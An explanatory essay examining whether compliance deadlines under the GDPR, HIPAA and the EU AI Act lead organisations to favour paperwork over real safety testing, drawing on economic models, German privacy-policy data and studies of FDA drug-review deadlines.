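# Do compliance deadlines crowd out substantive safety testing?

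## What is a compliance deadline, and what would it mean for one to crowd out testing?

A compliance deadline, which lawyers also call the application date, is the day from which a legal duty binds the organisations that a law covers. Legislatures usually give companies, hospitals and public bodies time to prepare for a complicated duty, often about two years. Laws on data protection, health data and artificial intelligence (AI) all work this way. The worry is that organisations spend this time writing the documents an inspector will ask for, and have too little time left to test whether their systems are safe.

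Suppose a small company sells software that sorts job applicants' CVs. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists such software among the high-risk uses of AI. From December 2027, a new product of this kind will need both a technical file and a round of tests before it goes on sale in the European Union. Only five engineers know the system well enough to write the file or run the tests. With twelve weeks left, they have sixty person-weeks of work available. The file takes forty-five, which leaves fifteen for tests, such as checking whether the software marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. Fifteen may be far too little, but that alone doesn't show that the deadline crowded out testing, because the company might have spent the same time on testing whatever the date.

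### The dates in the life of a law

An EU law has several dates that people often confuse. The Parliament and the Council first adopt the text, which is then published. Soon afterwards the law enters into force and becomes part of the legal order, but most of its duties may not bind anyone yet. Duties bind from their application date, which can differ between parts of the same law. Penalties sometimes start even later.

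The EU's AI Act shows all of these stages. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) gives 12 July 2024 as the date the text appeared in the Official Journal and 2 August 2026 as its general application date. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those providers until a year later.

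The United States has a similar practice under other names. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its security rules for health data in 2003, most organisations had until 20 April 2005 to comply. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations* reproduces the department's explanation that the statute allowed 24 months after adoption of a standard, and 36 months for small health plans.

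Many laws also exempt products that are already on sale. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the application date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.) So if the CV company sells its first copy a month before that date, it can keep selling the same design without the file or the tests. Anyone measuring a deadline's effect on testing therefore has to check first that the duty applied to the product.

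A regulator can also soften a date without moving it. In an enforcement-discretion window, the duty applies, but the regulator either has said it will not penalise some or all breaches or does not yet have the power to. The year before fines on general-purpose models became possible was a window of the second kind. A postponement changes the law, so there is no duty to breach until the new date. The EU postponed the deadline for high-risk systems in July 2026. By the dates in Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the amendment took effect six days before the old deadline. A customer whose contract requires a supplier to obey the law in force can complain of a breach during a window, but not after a postponement. For researchers, the difference matters because a window weakens enforcement without moving the date, so the deadline is a poor explanation for a fall in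 testing during one.

### Three laws

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs how organisations handle personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. EU legislators adopted it in April 2016, and it became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It applies to organisations anywhere that offer services to people in Europe. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) summarises the GDPR as requiring organisations to tell people how their data is used and on what legal basis, to obtain real consent where they rely on consent, and to build data protection into the design of their systems. Health data and other sensitive data get stricter protection.

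The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write regulations on the privacy and security of health information, according to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*. The Privacy Rule limits who may use and share patients' information. Its compliance deadline was 14 April 2003, with an extra year for small health plans (HHS, *Compliance Dates*). The Security Rule covers electronic records. Both rules bind health insurers and most doctors and hospitals, and the Security Rule also binds their "business associates", the contractors who handle patient data for them. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reported a revised Privacy Rule in November 2026. A stricter Security Rule, which HHS proposed in January 2025, has been delayed until July 2027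 at the earliest, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), a post by the EHR Association, a trade body for makers of health-record software.

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which are those with a listed use, such as hiring or exam scoring, and those that are safety parts of regulated products, such as the AI in a surgical robot. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on sale, must do most of the work. Before the sale, it must complete a conformity assessment, in which the company itself or an outside body checks that the system meets the legal requirements. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written to support the law, is presumed to comply. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2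 August 2028 for regulated products, both later than the EU first planned.

### Documents and evaluation

Documentation covers the records, policies, notices and technical files that state what an organisation did or promised. Substantive evaluation is work that could find a real fault and lead to changes in the system, such as a test, an analysis of the machines and data in use, or a staged attack. All three laws require some of each. The table sorts their main duties. Its source for HIPAA security is the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the official online text of the rule, and its source for GDPR security is *Article 32 Security of processing*.

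| Law | Mainly produces a document | Requires evaluation | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Privacy notices; records of data processing; contracts with outside processors | Regular testing of whether security measures work | Impact assessment before risky processing |
| HIPAA | Notice of privacy practices; written policies; contracts with business associates | Periodic technical evaluation; regular review of audit logs and access reports | Risk analysis of threats to the electronic health data held |
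| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Technical file; instructions for use; declaration of conformity | Testing before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Risk management system; signed and dated test reports |

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, *Article 9* requires the provider to finish testing before the system goes on sale, and to set the measures and pass marks before testing begins, so that the provider can't choose a flattering threshold after seeing the results. *Article 11* requires the technical file before the sale as well. For a product launching right at the application date, writing the file and testing the system compete for the same weeks. HIPAA's timetable is looser. The risk analysis was due on the compliance date, but the periodic evaluation recurs for as long as the organisation holds health data.

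The last column of the table is the hardest to interpret, because a document there can record real work. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what the technical file must contain, includes test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A provider can't honestly write those without testing something. Similarly, a hospital team has done a substantive evaluation if it lists every place where patient records are stored, finds an unencrypted backup and encrypts it, even though the output is a risk analysis in a folder. But a clinic can produce a folder with the same label by putting its own name on someone else's template. Federal auditors accounted for this problem in their ratings. In HHS's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), the second-worst of five ratings went to negligible efforts, and the example given is policies copied directly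 from an association's template.

Checklists can blur the distinction again. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide from a German research institute, turns the AI Act's duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity partly into yes-or-no items. One item is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A "yes" establishes that a report exists, but not that the test was hard enough for the system to fail.

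In some cases, HIPAA lets a written explanation replace a particular test. The Security Rule classes the testing of emergency plans as "addressable", which means that an organisation that judges it unreasonable in its circumstances may record its reasons and adopt an equivalent measure, if a reasonable one exists. Comparing the number of documents with the number of tests would therefore misrepresent how much evaluation an organisation does. It is better to ask whether each piece of work could have revealed a fault that somebody would then have fixed.

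### What counts as crowding out

A compliance deadline crowds out testing when it results in less substantive evaluation than the same duty would have produced with a different deadline or none. This is hard to observe because the comparison is with something that didn't happen.

In the earlier example, the five engineers did fifteen weeks of testing. If the company would have done thirty weeks under a deadline six months later, the earlier deadline crowded out fifteen. If the company also spent only five weeks on testing before the law existed, the law as a whole tripled its testing, even though the company did half as much as it would have under the later deadline. A critic and a defender of the law could therefore each cite a true statement about its effect on testing.

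The choice of comparison also matters because a duty with no date may produce no testing, since nobody ever has to start. A deadline can therefore reduce testing compared with a later deadline but increase it compared with no deadline, so a claim that deadlines harm testing is incomplete without a stated alternative.

Weeks of work are also only a rough measure, because a test that ends too late for engineers to change the design takes as long as an earlier one but does much less good.

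Four other situations look like crowding out from the outside, since in each of them the deadline arrives and the testing is thin.

Some organisations would not test whatever the deadline. They have no testers and no plan to hire any, and they adopt the visible signs of following a rule without the practice behind it, which scholars call symbolic compliance. Evidence of this would come from what they did before the law and what they do with the extra time when a deadline is postponed. If a year's delay brings no more testing, lack of time was not the obstacle.

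Other companies put testing off until after the deadline. An auditor who visits in the week of the deadline sees a complete file and an untested system, but one who visits a year later may find that the tests have been done. Distinguishing a delay from a lasting loss of testing takes records that run well past the deadline, which the dated test reports required by Annex IV could in principle provide. A delay may still do harm, because a hiring system that goes untested for its first six months on sale has already sorted real applicants. Testing it late would also breach Article 9.

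Poor documents and poor tests often occur together, which is evidence against crowding out, because effort taken from testing should have improved the documents. In the HHS audits, 54 of the 63 health organisations examined on risk analysis received one of the three lowest ratings, but so did 67 of a separate 103 examined on the content of their privacy notices, which is purely paperwork. Organisations did better at posting the notice on a website, where 75 of the 103 received one of the top two ratings. Lack of money or skill, or little fear of inspection, would explain these results at least as well as a shift from testing to writing. The audits also took place more than a decade after the original deadlines, so they can't show what happened at the time. Stronger evidence of crowding out would be budgets or timesheets showing that drafting hours rose as testing hours fell in the months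 before a deadline.

The remaining possibility is that nobody yet knows how to run the test. *Article 15* of the AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring these qualities. The duty came before an agreed method of checking it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions, so a provider may also be unsure what the law demands. A later deadline helps here only if someone uses the time to develop the method. If companies with plenty of staff and no pressing deadline don't run the test either, the cause is probably a missing method rather than crowding out. A jump in testing soon after a usable method appears, with the deadline unchanged, would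 also suggest that the method had been missing.

The most direct evidence on crowding out would come from similar organisations that faced the same duty on different dates. HIPAA created something close to this when it gave small health plans an extra year to comply, and the AI Act will do so again, with duties on listed uses applying eight months before those on regulated products. In both cases, though, the groups differ in more than their deadlines. Small health plans also had fewer staff, and makers of medical devices and other regulated products have long experience of safety testing that a seller of hiring software may lack. Because these differences could also affect testing, a researcher would have to track how testing changed within each group as its own deadline approached and passed.

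## Why might a deadline favour documents over tests?

An inspector can see within minutes that a technical file is missing. Finding out that nobody ran a proper test takes more skill, and perhaps rerunning it. A company that is short of time and mainly wants to avoid penalties therefore has reason to write the file first. With more time, it might run the test as well, depending on what the test costs and what the company gains from it.

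### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has 100 person-days of skilled work available before the deadline, each costing €1,000. The law requires a file, which takes 60 person-days, and a full safety test, which takes 80. The penalty is €500,000 for each missing item that an inspector notices. The chance of an inspection is 30%. An inspector has a 90% chance of noticing a missing file, but only a 20% chance of noticing a missing test.

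Writing the file costs the firm 60 and saves it 135 in expected penalties. Running the test costs 80 and saves only 30, so the firm writes the file and skips the test. It would do the same with 1,000 days available, because the test loses money whenever the firm runs it.

Now suppose the regulator trains its inspectors, so that they notice a missing test with probability 0.7. The test then saves the firm 105, more than it costs. The firm would like to do both the test and the file, but together they take 140 days and it has 100. It spends the time on the file because that brings the larger gain.

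| Job | Cost | Expected penalty avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 60 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 500 = 135 | 75 |
| Test, untrained inspectors | 80 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 500 = 30 | −50 |
| Test, trained inspectors | 80 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 500 = 105 | 25 |

An outsider would see a complete file and no test whether the firm expects trained or untrained inspectors. But the deadline crowds out the test only if the firm expects trained ones. In that case the firm lacks time, and it would run the test if it had 40 more days. If it expects untrained inspectors, it would skip the test even with the extra days, because it has too little incentive to run it.

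Several other changes would create enough incentive to run the test without changing the deadline. If everything else stays as it was before the training, the test becomes worthwhile once inspectors notice its absence more than about 53% of the time, once the chance of inspection exceeds 80%, or once the penalty exceeds 1,333. The first change makes the duty easier to verify, and the other two strengthen enforcement.

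The example leaves out a good deal, probably most importantly the firm's own loss from a fault, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. If the test had a one-in-five chance of preventing a fault that would cost the firm 300, it would be worth another 60. With the 30 in avoided penalties, the test would be worth 90 in total, enough to justify its cost even with untrained inspectors. The firm counts harm to other people, such as job applicants whom the software wrongly rejects, only if somebody makes it pay for that harm.

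The firm could also test after the deadline. Suppose the chance of inspection is spread evenly over the following year, and the firm finishes its test a month late. With trained inspectors, the delay costs it about a twelfth of 105, or roughly 9, so a late test is still worth running and the deadline would only postpone it.

Staff time isn't fixed either. With trained inspectors, the firm could do half the test itself and hire outsiders for the other 40 days, and this would be worthwhile at any rate below about 1.6 a day. The deadline prevents the test only if qualified testers cost more than that or aren't available. In that case, the shortage of testers contributes as much as the deadline.

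Finally, the sums assume a separate penalty for each missing item. If the law imposes a single penalty of 500 however many duties a firm breaches, lack of time can do more damage. With trained inspectors, a firm that does neither job expects to pay 145.5. Writing only the file reduces this to 105, a saving of 40.5 for 60 of work, so the file alone is no longer worth writing. Doing both takes 140 of work and saves 145.5. A firm with 140 days would do both, and a firm with 100 would do neither.

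### Rewards for what can be measured

The firm in the example neglects the test because inspectors can't easily see whether it happened. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines the same problem in employment, where a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Pay that depends on the measured tasks makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from the unmeasured ones. In one of the paper's examples, critics of paying teachers by pupils' test scores expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

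Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss deadlines in building contracts. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward builders for finishing on time, but contracts for home remodelling seldom do, although delays are common and can badly disrupt the household. They explain the difference by what the buyer can check. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify the quality and monitor it. A homeowner can measure the finishing date but not the builder's attention to detail, so a bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put more effort into finishing on time and less into the details. They prove that, under their assumptions, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus. The crucial assumptions are that an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other, that the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, and that the builder will do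 a certain amount of work without any bonus.

Applied to regulation, that last assumption means that weakening the penalty for a missing file would help testing only in firms that already have their own reason to test. A firm without one would just stop writing files.

Rewarding the measured task doesn't always harm the other one. For two tasks, one measured and one not, the numerator in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward is

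B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is the effect of work on one task on the difficulty of the other, and is positive if the other gets harder and negative if it gets easier. Suppose B₁ is 2, B₂ is 3 and C₂₂ is 1. The numerator is then 0.5 if C₁₂ is 0.5, and 3.5 if C₁₂ is −0.5. The denominator, which allows for the worker's dislike of risk, is the same in both cases, so the best reward is seven times as large when work on one task makes the other easier.

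The effect of a compliance deadline depends largely on whether writing the documents makes testing easier. A list of every system that holds patient data is useful to a tester, but a privacy notice for the website probably isn't. The theory doesn't account for timing, but a close deadline probably makes documentation and testing compete more, because the same engineers have fewer free days for either.

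Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. In a company facing a deadline, this would mean having testers whom managers can't reassign to paperwork. The remedy works less well when only the engineers who built the system know enough to write its technical file.

### Privacy policies in Germany

Firms' responses to the GDPR can show whether they favour the duty that is easier to verify. A privacy policy must contain certain items, such as the legal basis for using people's data, and explain them in clear and plain language. An official can check the items against a list, but has no agreed way to decide whether the language is plain enough. *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) compares how German firms responded to the two requirements, which it calls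 disclosure and readability.

The analysis begins with an inspection game, a model in which a firm chooses which of two requirements to meet, disclosure and readability, while a regulator chooses which to check. Neither knows what the other has chosen. The firm's policy is worth v to it if the regulator doesn't challenge it, and nothing if the regulator finds a breach of either requirement. Meeting each requirement costs the firm k, which is less than half of v. Checks cost the regulator nothing and never lead to a false accusation, but they can miss a breach. A check is more likely to detect missing disclosure than poor readability, and the probability is above one half for each. A well-funded regulator can check both requirements, while a poorly funded one can check only one.

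For example, suppose v is 100 and the chance of detection is 0.9 for missing disclosure and 0.6 for poor readability. A well-funded regulator always checks both. The firm then always discloses, and it also writes readably if k is below v × 0.6/(1 + 0.6), or 37.5. A poorly funded regulator makes only one check and has to choose it at random, because a firm that knew which one to expect would neglect the other requirement. The firm then meets both requirements only if k is below about 26.5. So if each requirement costs 30, the firm meets both under the well-funded regulator but only one under the poorly funded regulator, and it chooses disclosure 60% of the time.

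Ganglmair and colleagues used the Internet Archive's copies of old web pages to collect 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms had posted between 2014 and mid-2021. They measured disclosure by the number of topics in a policy and by a word count that gives more weight to topics the GDPR requires. They measured readability with the German version of the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is lower for text with long sentences and long words, and with a less popular index called the LIW. They chose the LIW because it best predicted about 4,000 human judgements on which of two passages was easier to read.

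After the GDPR took effect, policies covered about 50% more topics, and their weighted word count rose by almost 80%. These published figures treat the coefficients of a logarithmic regression as percentages. An exact conversion gives increases of about 63% and 118%. Readability hardly changed. The Flesch score worsened by about 4%, while the LIW improved by 0.4%.

The model also predicts more readable policies where regulators have more money. Germany allows a test of this because each of its 16 states has its own data protection authority with its own budget. The Flesch score worsened less in states with larger budgets per firm, but the effect is small. An extra €10 per firm goes with a decline about 0.2 percentage points smaller. The result is also statistically weak, significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the LIW showed no clear effect. Disclosure didn't vary detectably with the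 budget, which fits the idea that firms disclose whether or not the regulator is well funded.

A comparison between industries gave similarly mixed results. The researchers took the UK data protection regulator's activity in an industry before 2018 as a sign of how much scrutiny German firms in that industry would expect. The Flesch score fell by 3.2% in the industries where the regulator had been most active, 4.8% in those with a middling amount of enforcement, and 4.5% in those where it had taken no action, so more scrutiny didn't consistently go with clearer writing.

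A simpler explanation for the poor readability scores may be that the GDPR made firms add material on legal bases and individual rights, which is hard to write about in plain language. Firms didn't ignore readability altogether, since the policies that were least readable beforehand improved on both measures, although the most readable ones got worse.

This is good evidence that firms respond more to a requirement that officials can easily check. It doesn't show what effect the deadline had, because both requirements applied to every firm from the same day. If anything, it suggests that lack of time wasn't the main obstacle, since average readability improved little or not at all over the three years after the deadline. Rewriting a policy is a much smaller job than testing a system, so the size of the gap may not be the same for safety tests.

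### When documents come to count as compliance

The inspectors in the worked example know that a file can't replace a test, even if they often fail to notice that the test is missing. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that courts and regulators can stop seeing the difference. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) explains her account and applies it to privacy.

Edelman studied how American employers responded to the ban on discrimination in the Civil Rights Act. The Act didn't define discrimination, so lawyers and personnel managers had to work out what their companies should do. They tended to treat the law as a risk of being sued and responded with written policies, training, complaint procedures and diversity officers, which companies copied from one another. Employees with complaints then went through a process the company had designed, and many went no further. Judges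 first mentioned such procedures in their decisions, later treated them as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, and sometimes came to accept their existence as sufficient proof of compliance, so a company could benefit from having a complaints board even if it rejected every complaint.

Waldman sees the same thing in privacy law, which also combines vague standards with demands for paperwork. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with one executive's remark that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that a design could go ahead because the privacy team had checked the boxes.

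After a privacy case against Google, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme. Waldman read the redacted public version of the 2012 report. The assessor concluded that Google's privacy controls were working, and the evidence cited was Google's own description of them. The FTC's order allowed an independent assessment to rely on the company's account in this way.

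Interviews like these can show that some companies confuse paperwork with protection, but not how many do. Waldman met many of the interviewees at industry conferences and made no comparison with similar companies that faced no such law. A company that keeps a log can also run real tests. Waldman accepts that many compliance structures restrain the misuse of data, and that in 2020 it was too early to say how far courts would defer to them under the GDPR.

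Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer who represented Google when the FTC investigated it in 2011, defended assessments against this criticism in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen*. Gidari argued that they work well inside companies because employees lose their jobs, and companies face prosecution, when they don't. A large company also has dozens of products, too many for regular formal audits. Gidari has seen the process from the inside but also has an interest in defending it, and gave no figures. Waldman did not count how often an assessment had led a company to change or abandon a product, and that count would do the most to settle the disagreement.

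If Edelman and Waldman are right, extensions are even less useful than the worked example suggests. Once an inspector accepts the file as proof that the test took place, the chance of noticing a missing test falls towards zero, and extra time won't make the test worth running. Repetition may make the problem worse. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, a sequel of sorts to *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argues that professionals who keep completing impact assessments come to believe that privacy law consists of filling out documents.

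The date itself could favour documents if a duty applies before anyone has published usable guidance on testing. Waldman points out that companies have to interpret a vague law before regulators and courts do, and that their interpretations can become entrenched in the meantime. Without guidance, companies may settle on a set of documents, and regulators may later accept it because everyone uses it. Postponing the date would help only if the guidance were published before the new date.

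### How a date can help testing

One reason to expect a deadline to increase testing is that it can lead executives to release money. Without a deadline, safety tests compete for staff with work that brings in revenue. According to Waldman, the threat of a fine of 4% of global revenue does a lot to make privacy a priority for executives, and privacy staff gain influence over company decisions by stressing legal risk. In the worked example, the firm might not have set aside the 100 person-days without the deadline. If so, even a partial test in the 40 days left after preparing the file would be more than the firm would otherwise have done. But executives who release money to reduce legal risk may prefer to spend it on documents.

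A deadline can also end procrastination. Take the test that costs 80 and saves 105, and suppose the manager responsible for it gives anything after this week only 80% of its full weight. Starting the test now is worth 0.8 × 105 − 80, or 4, while planning to start it next week is worth 0.8 × (105 − 80), or 20. So the manager puts it off, and does the same next week for the same reason. With a deadline, there is a last week in which the test can start and still finish in time. In that week the choice is between 4 and nothing, so the manager starts the test. A manager who underestimates how long the test takes will miss that week, which is a particular risk with a kind of test the firm has never run.

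It is unclear how often this happens with safety tests, but there is a hint of it in the German privacy policies. Ganglmair and colleagues found no change in disclosure when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and a sudden jump when it took effect in May 2018. Many firms seem to have published nothing new until they had to, though some may have finished their drafts early and held them back. Privacy policies are also documents, which a firm can finish in a last-minute rush more easily than it can finish a test.

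The third reason is that some of the required paperwork must be done before testing. A company can't test the security of a database it has forgotten it owns. The GDPR gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. As Waldman notes, companies therefore have to build systems to find and sort that data. Testers can use the resulting inventory to find what they need to test.

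This can change the result of the worked example. Suppose 45 of the file's 60 days go on an inventory that the testers would otherwise have had to compile themselves. Once the file exists, the test takes only 35 more days. Both jobs together take 95 days, and with trained inspectors the firm does both by the original date. With untrained inspectors the test still isn't worthwhile for the firm, but it falls short by only 5 instead of 50, and would become worthwhile if a fault also caused the firm a small loss of its own. These results hold only if the inventory covers the firm's actual systems. If the firm has copied its file from a template, the testers still have 80 days of work.

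## Does evaluation get worse when evaluators work against a date?

The closest evidence comes from drug review and financial auditing. In both fields, the US government set time limits on evaluations that people were already doing, so researchers can compare the quality of the work under different limits. Drug review also leaves a public record of mistakes, because a dangerous drug that is approved may later need a new warning or leave the market. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the faults that companies' own tests missed before the GDPR or HIPAA took effect.

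### Review clocks for new drugs

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The agency's staff study the trial results and settle the doses, uses and warnings on the label. For two decades they worked without effective time limits, and critics complained that they were too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the FDA would work to deadlines (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012).

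These "review clocks" start when a company submits its application. The FDA had six months to review priority drugs, which clearly improve on existing treatments or treat a condition that has no satisfactory one. It had 12 months for standard drugs, cut to ten months after 1997. It had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a drug missed its date, it couldn't count towards the target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry its review. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008).

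Carpenter and colleagues first examined when approvals happened, using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug it had not yet approved. With a six-month clock, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before the clocks were introduced, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, the peak moved with the deadline, from the twelfth month under the 12-month clock to the tenth under the 10-month clock, although the fall after the tenth month was not statistically significant. Little other than the deadline could plausibly explain this shift.

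To test whether last-minute approvals were worse, the second part of the study followed 337 drugs that companies had submitted between 1993 and 2006. It compared drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before with those approved at any other time. Deadline approvals had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the most prominent safety warning on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had about 70% more safety alerts, but didn't differ clearly in how often companies stopped selling a particular dose or form of the drug.

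These figures control for the year, the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience in getting drugs approved. They are odds ratios, although the paper describes them as ratios of probabilities. If 5% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of deadline approvals did. Both estimates are very imprecise. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

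Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when the FDA writes the label and may consult a committee of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by HHS's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications and about rushing to finish labels. Drugs with a review clock were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an outside committee. Deadline approvals seemed less likely to go before one than other approvals in the same period, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. If rushed labelling is the problem, one would expect new black-box warnings later, since they add information that the label should perhaps have contained from the start.

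An agency working against a deadline has much the same incentives as a firm that writes the technical file and skips the test. A missed deadline is visible at once and costs the agency money, while an unsafe approval may take years to discover and may never be traced to a hurried review.

### A dispute over a handful of drugs

The larger of the two odds ratios is based on very few withdrawals. The FDA's own count covers 314 drugs that companies submitted from 1993 to 2004, slightly fewer than the 2012 study covers. By the end of 2007, 11 of them had left the market for safety reasons. Five were among the 88 deadline approvals (5.7%) and six were among the other 226 (2.7%). If the FDA had approved just two of those five drugs at some other time, both rates would have been 3.5%.

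The five included the painkiller Vioxx and the cholesterol drug Baycol. But the reviews of the six in the other group don't look unhurried either. The FDA approved one of them, Orlaam, 18 days after receiving the application. Another, the painkiller Duract, went through three rounds of review over more than two years and still left the market within a year of approval.

The argument over these numbers began in March 2008, when Carpenter published an earlier study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA found errors in it and said its own records showed no significant difference between the two groups. Carpenter replied in July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well. Fierce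 Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reported further figures through 2007.

The table shows the share of drugs in each group that later received a black-box warning or left the market. The last row combines the FDA's separate lists of warnings and withdrawals, and counts each of the four drugs on both lists only once.

| Figures | Deadline approvals | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|
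| Carpenter's original study, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Carpenter's corrected figures, July 2008 | 15% | 5% |
| Carpenter's figures through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |
| FDA's lists through 2007 | 14.8% | 10.2% |

The last two rows nearly match for drugs approved at other times but differ for the deadline approvals, where 20% of 88 is about 18 drugs and the FDA's lists contain 13. About five drugs therefore account for the difference between a doubling of the risk and a modest increase. On the FDA's lists, neither the gap in withdrawals nor the gap in warnings is statistically significant. If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least as large about 19% of the time for withdrawals and 40% for warnings.

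In 2017, three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, published *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 study. They argued that the study's data contained several clear errors and that it left out obvious confounders, factors that could affect both the timing of an approval and the safety of the drug. When they corrected the data and added plausible confounders, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship between time limits and later safety problems.

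One possible confounder is whether the FDA approved the drug in the first round of review. Under the agency's definition, every deadline approval did come in the first round. Many of the others came only after the FDA had sent the application back, which gave the agency more time and often more data. Drugs that went through a second round might therefore be safer, regardless of when they were approved. But the FDA sends applications back because it has doubts, so these drugs might also have been riskier to begin with. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

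Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this in the 2012 study by comparing deadline approvals with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed. They report that the results agreed with their main findings. They also matched deadline approvals with similar drugs approved at other times. The estimates varied with the method, but deadline approvals were not significantly safer in any of their checks. Carpenter doesn't appear to have published a reply to the 2017 comment.

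The effect of deadlines on timing is well established, but their effect on safety, though plausible, is much less certain. The 6.92 figure is not a reliable measure of the harm they do. With so few withdrawals, a study could easily exaggerate a small effect or miss a real doubling of the risk, so the lack of a significant result in the FDA's data doesn't show that deadlines are harmless. Deadline approvals still have higher rates of both withdrawals and warnings in the FDA's own lists.

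Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that the 1992 law made drugs less safe overall, because the study compares drugs approved at different times relative to their deadlines, all under that law. The law also brought in money for reviewers, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Patients got new treatments sooner, and some presumably lived longer as a result. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

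### Rushing before the holidays

Regulators also hurry before dates that have no legal force. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, December accounts for 18.6% of approvals, more than double the average for the other months. In the US alone, the figure is about 15%. The FDA approves about 45% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the two earlier ten-day periods.

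Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators like to finish pending work before a natural break. The surges follow local customs. Approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. Formal targets don't explain the surges. As far as Cohen and colleagues know, no drug regulator has to approve a certain number of drugs by the end of the calendar year. The FDA reports its output by financial year, which ends in September, so an annual quota would produce a peak then.

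Drugs approved in these surges later have more reported side effects, including more hospitalisations and deaths, than drugs for the same diseases approved at other times. The excess is larger in Decembers that follow a slow year, when regulators have more catching up to do. The December drugs were no more novel than the others and had spent no longer under review, which suggests that regulators weren't saving difficult cases for the end of the year. The American data also contain no bulge of standard applications in February or of priority ones in June, which would be expected if drug companies had timed their applications to get a lenient December review.

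The study also has weaknesses. A popular drug collects more reports of side effects because more people take it, and Cohen and colleagues could check for this only with US usage data. Their dates for other countries come from a commercial database that records when a drug was registered or launched, so some of the international surge may be a surge in launches. Still, reports of side effects are far more common than withdrawals, so these results don't depend on a handful of drugs, and they make the disputed findings about the review clocks somewhat easier to believe.

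They also suggest that removing official deadlines might not remove time pressure. If the FDA had no review clocks, its staff would probably still rush some decisions before Christmas. A company with no legal deadline for its safety tests may also rush them to meet a product launch or the end of a financial quarter.

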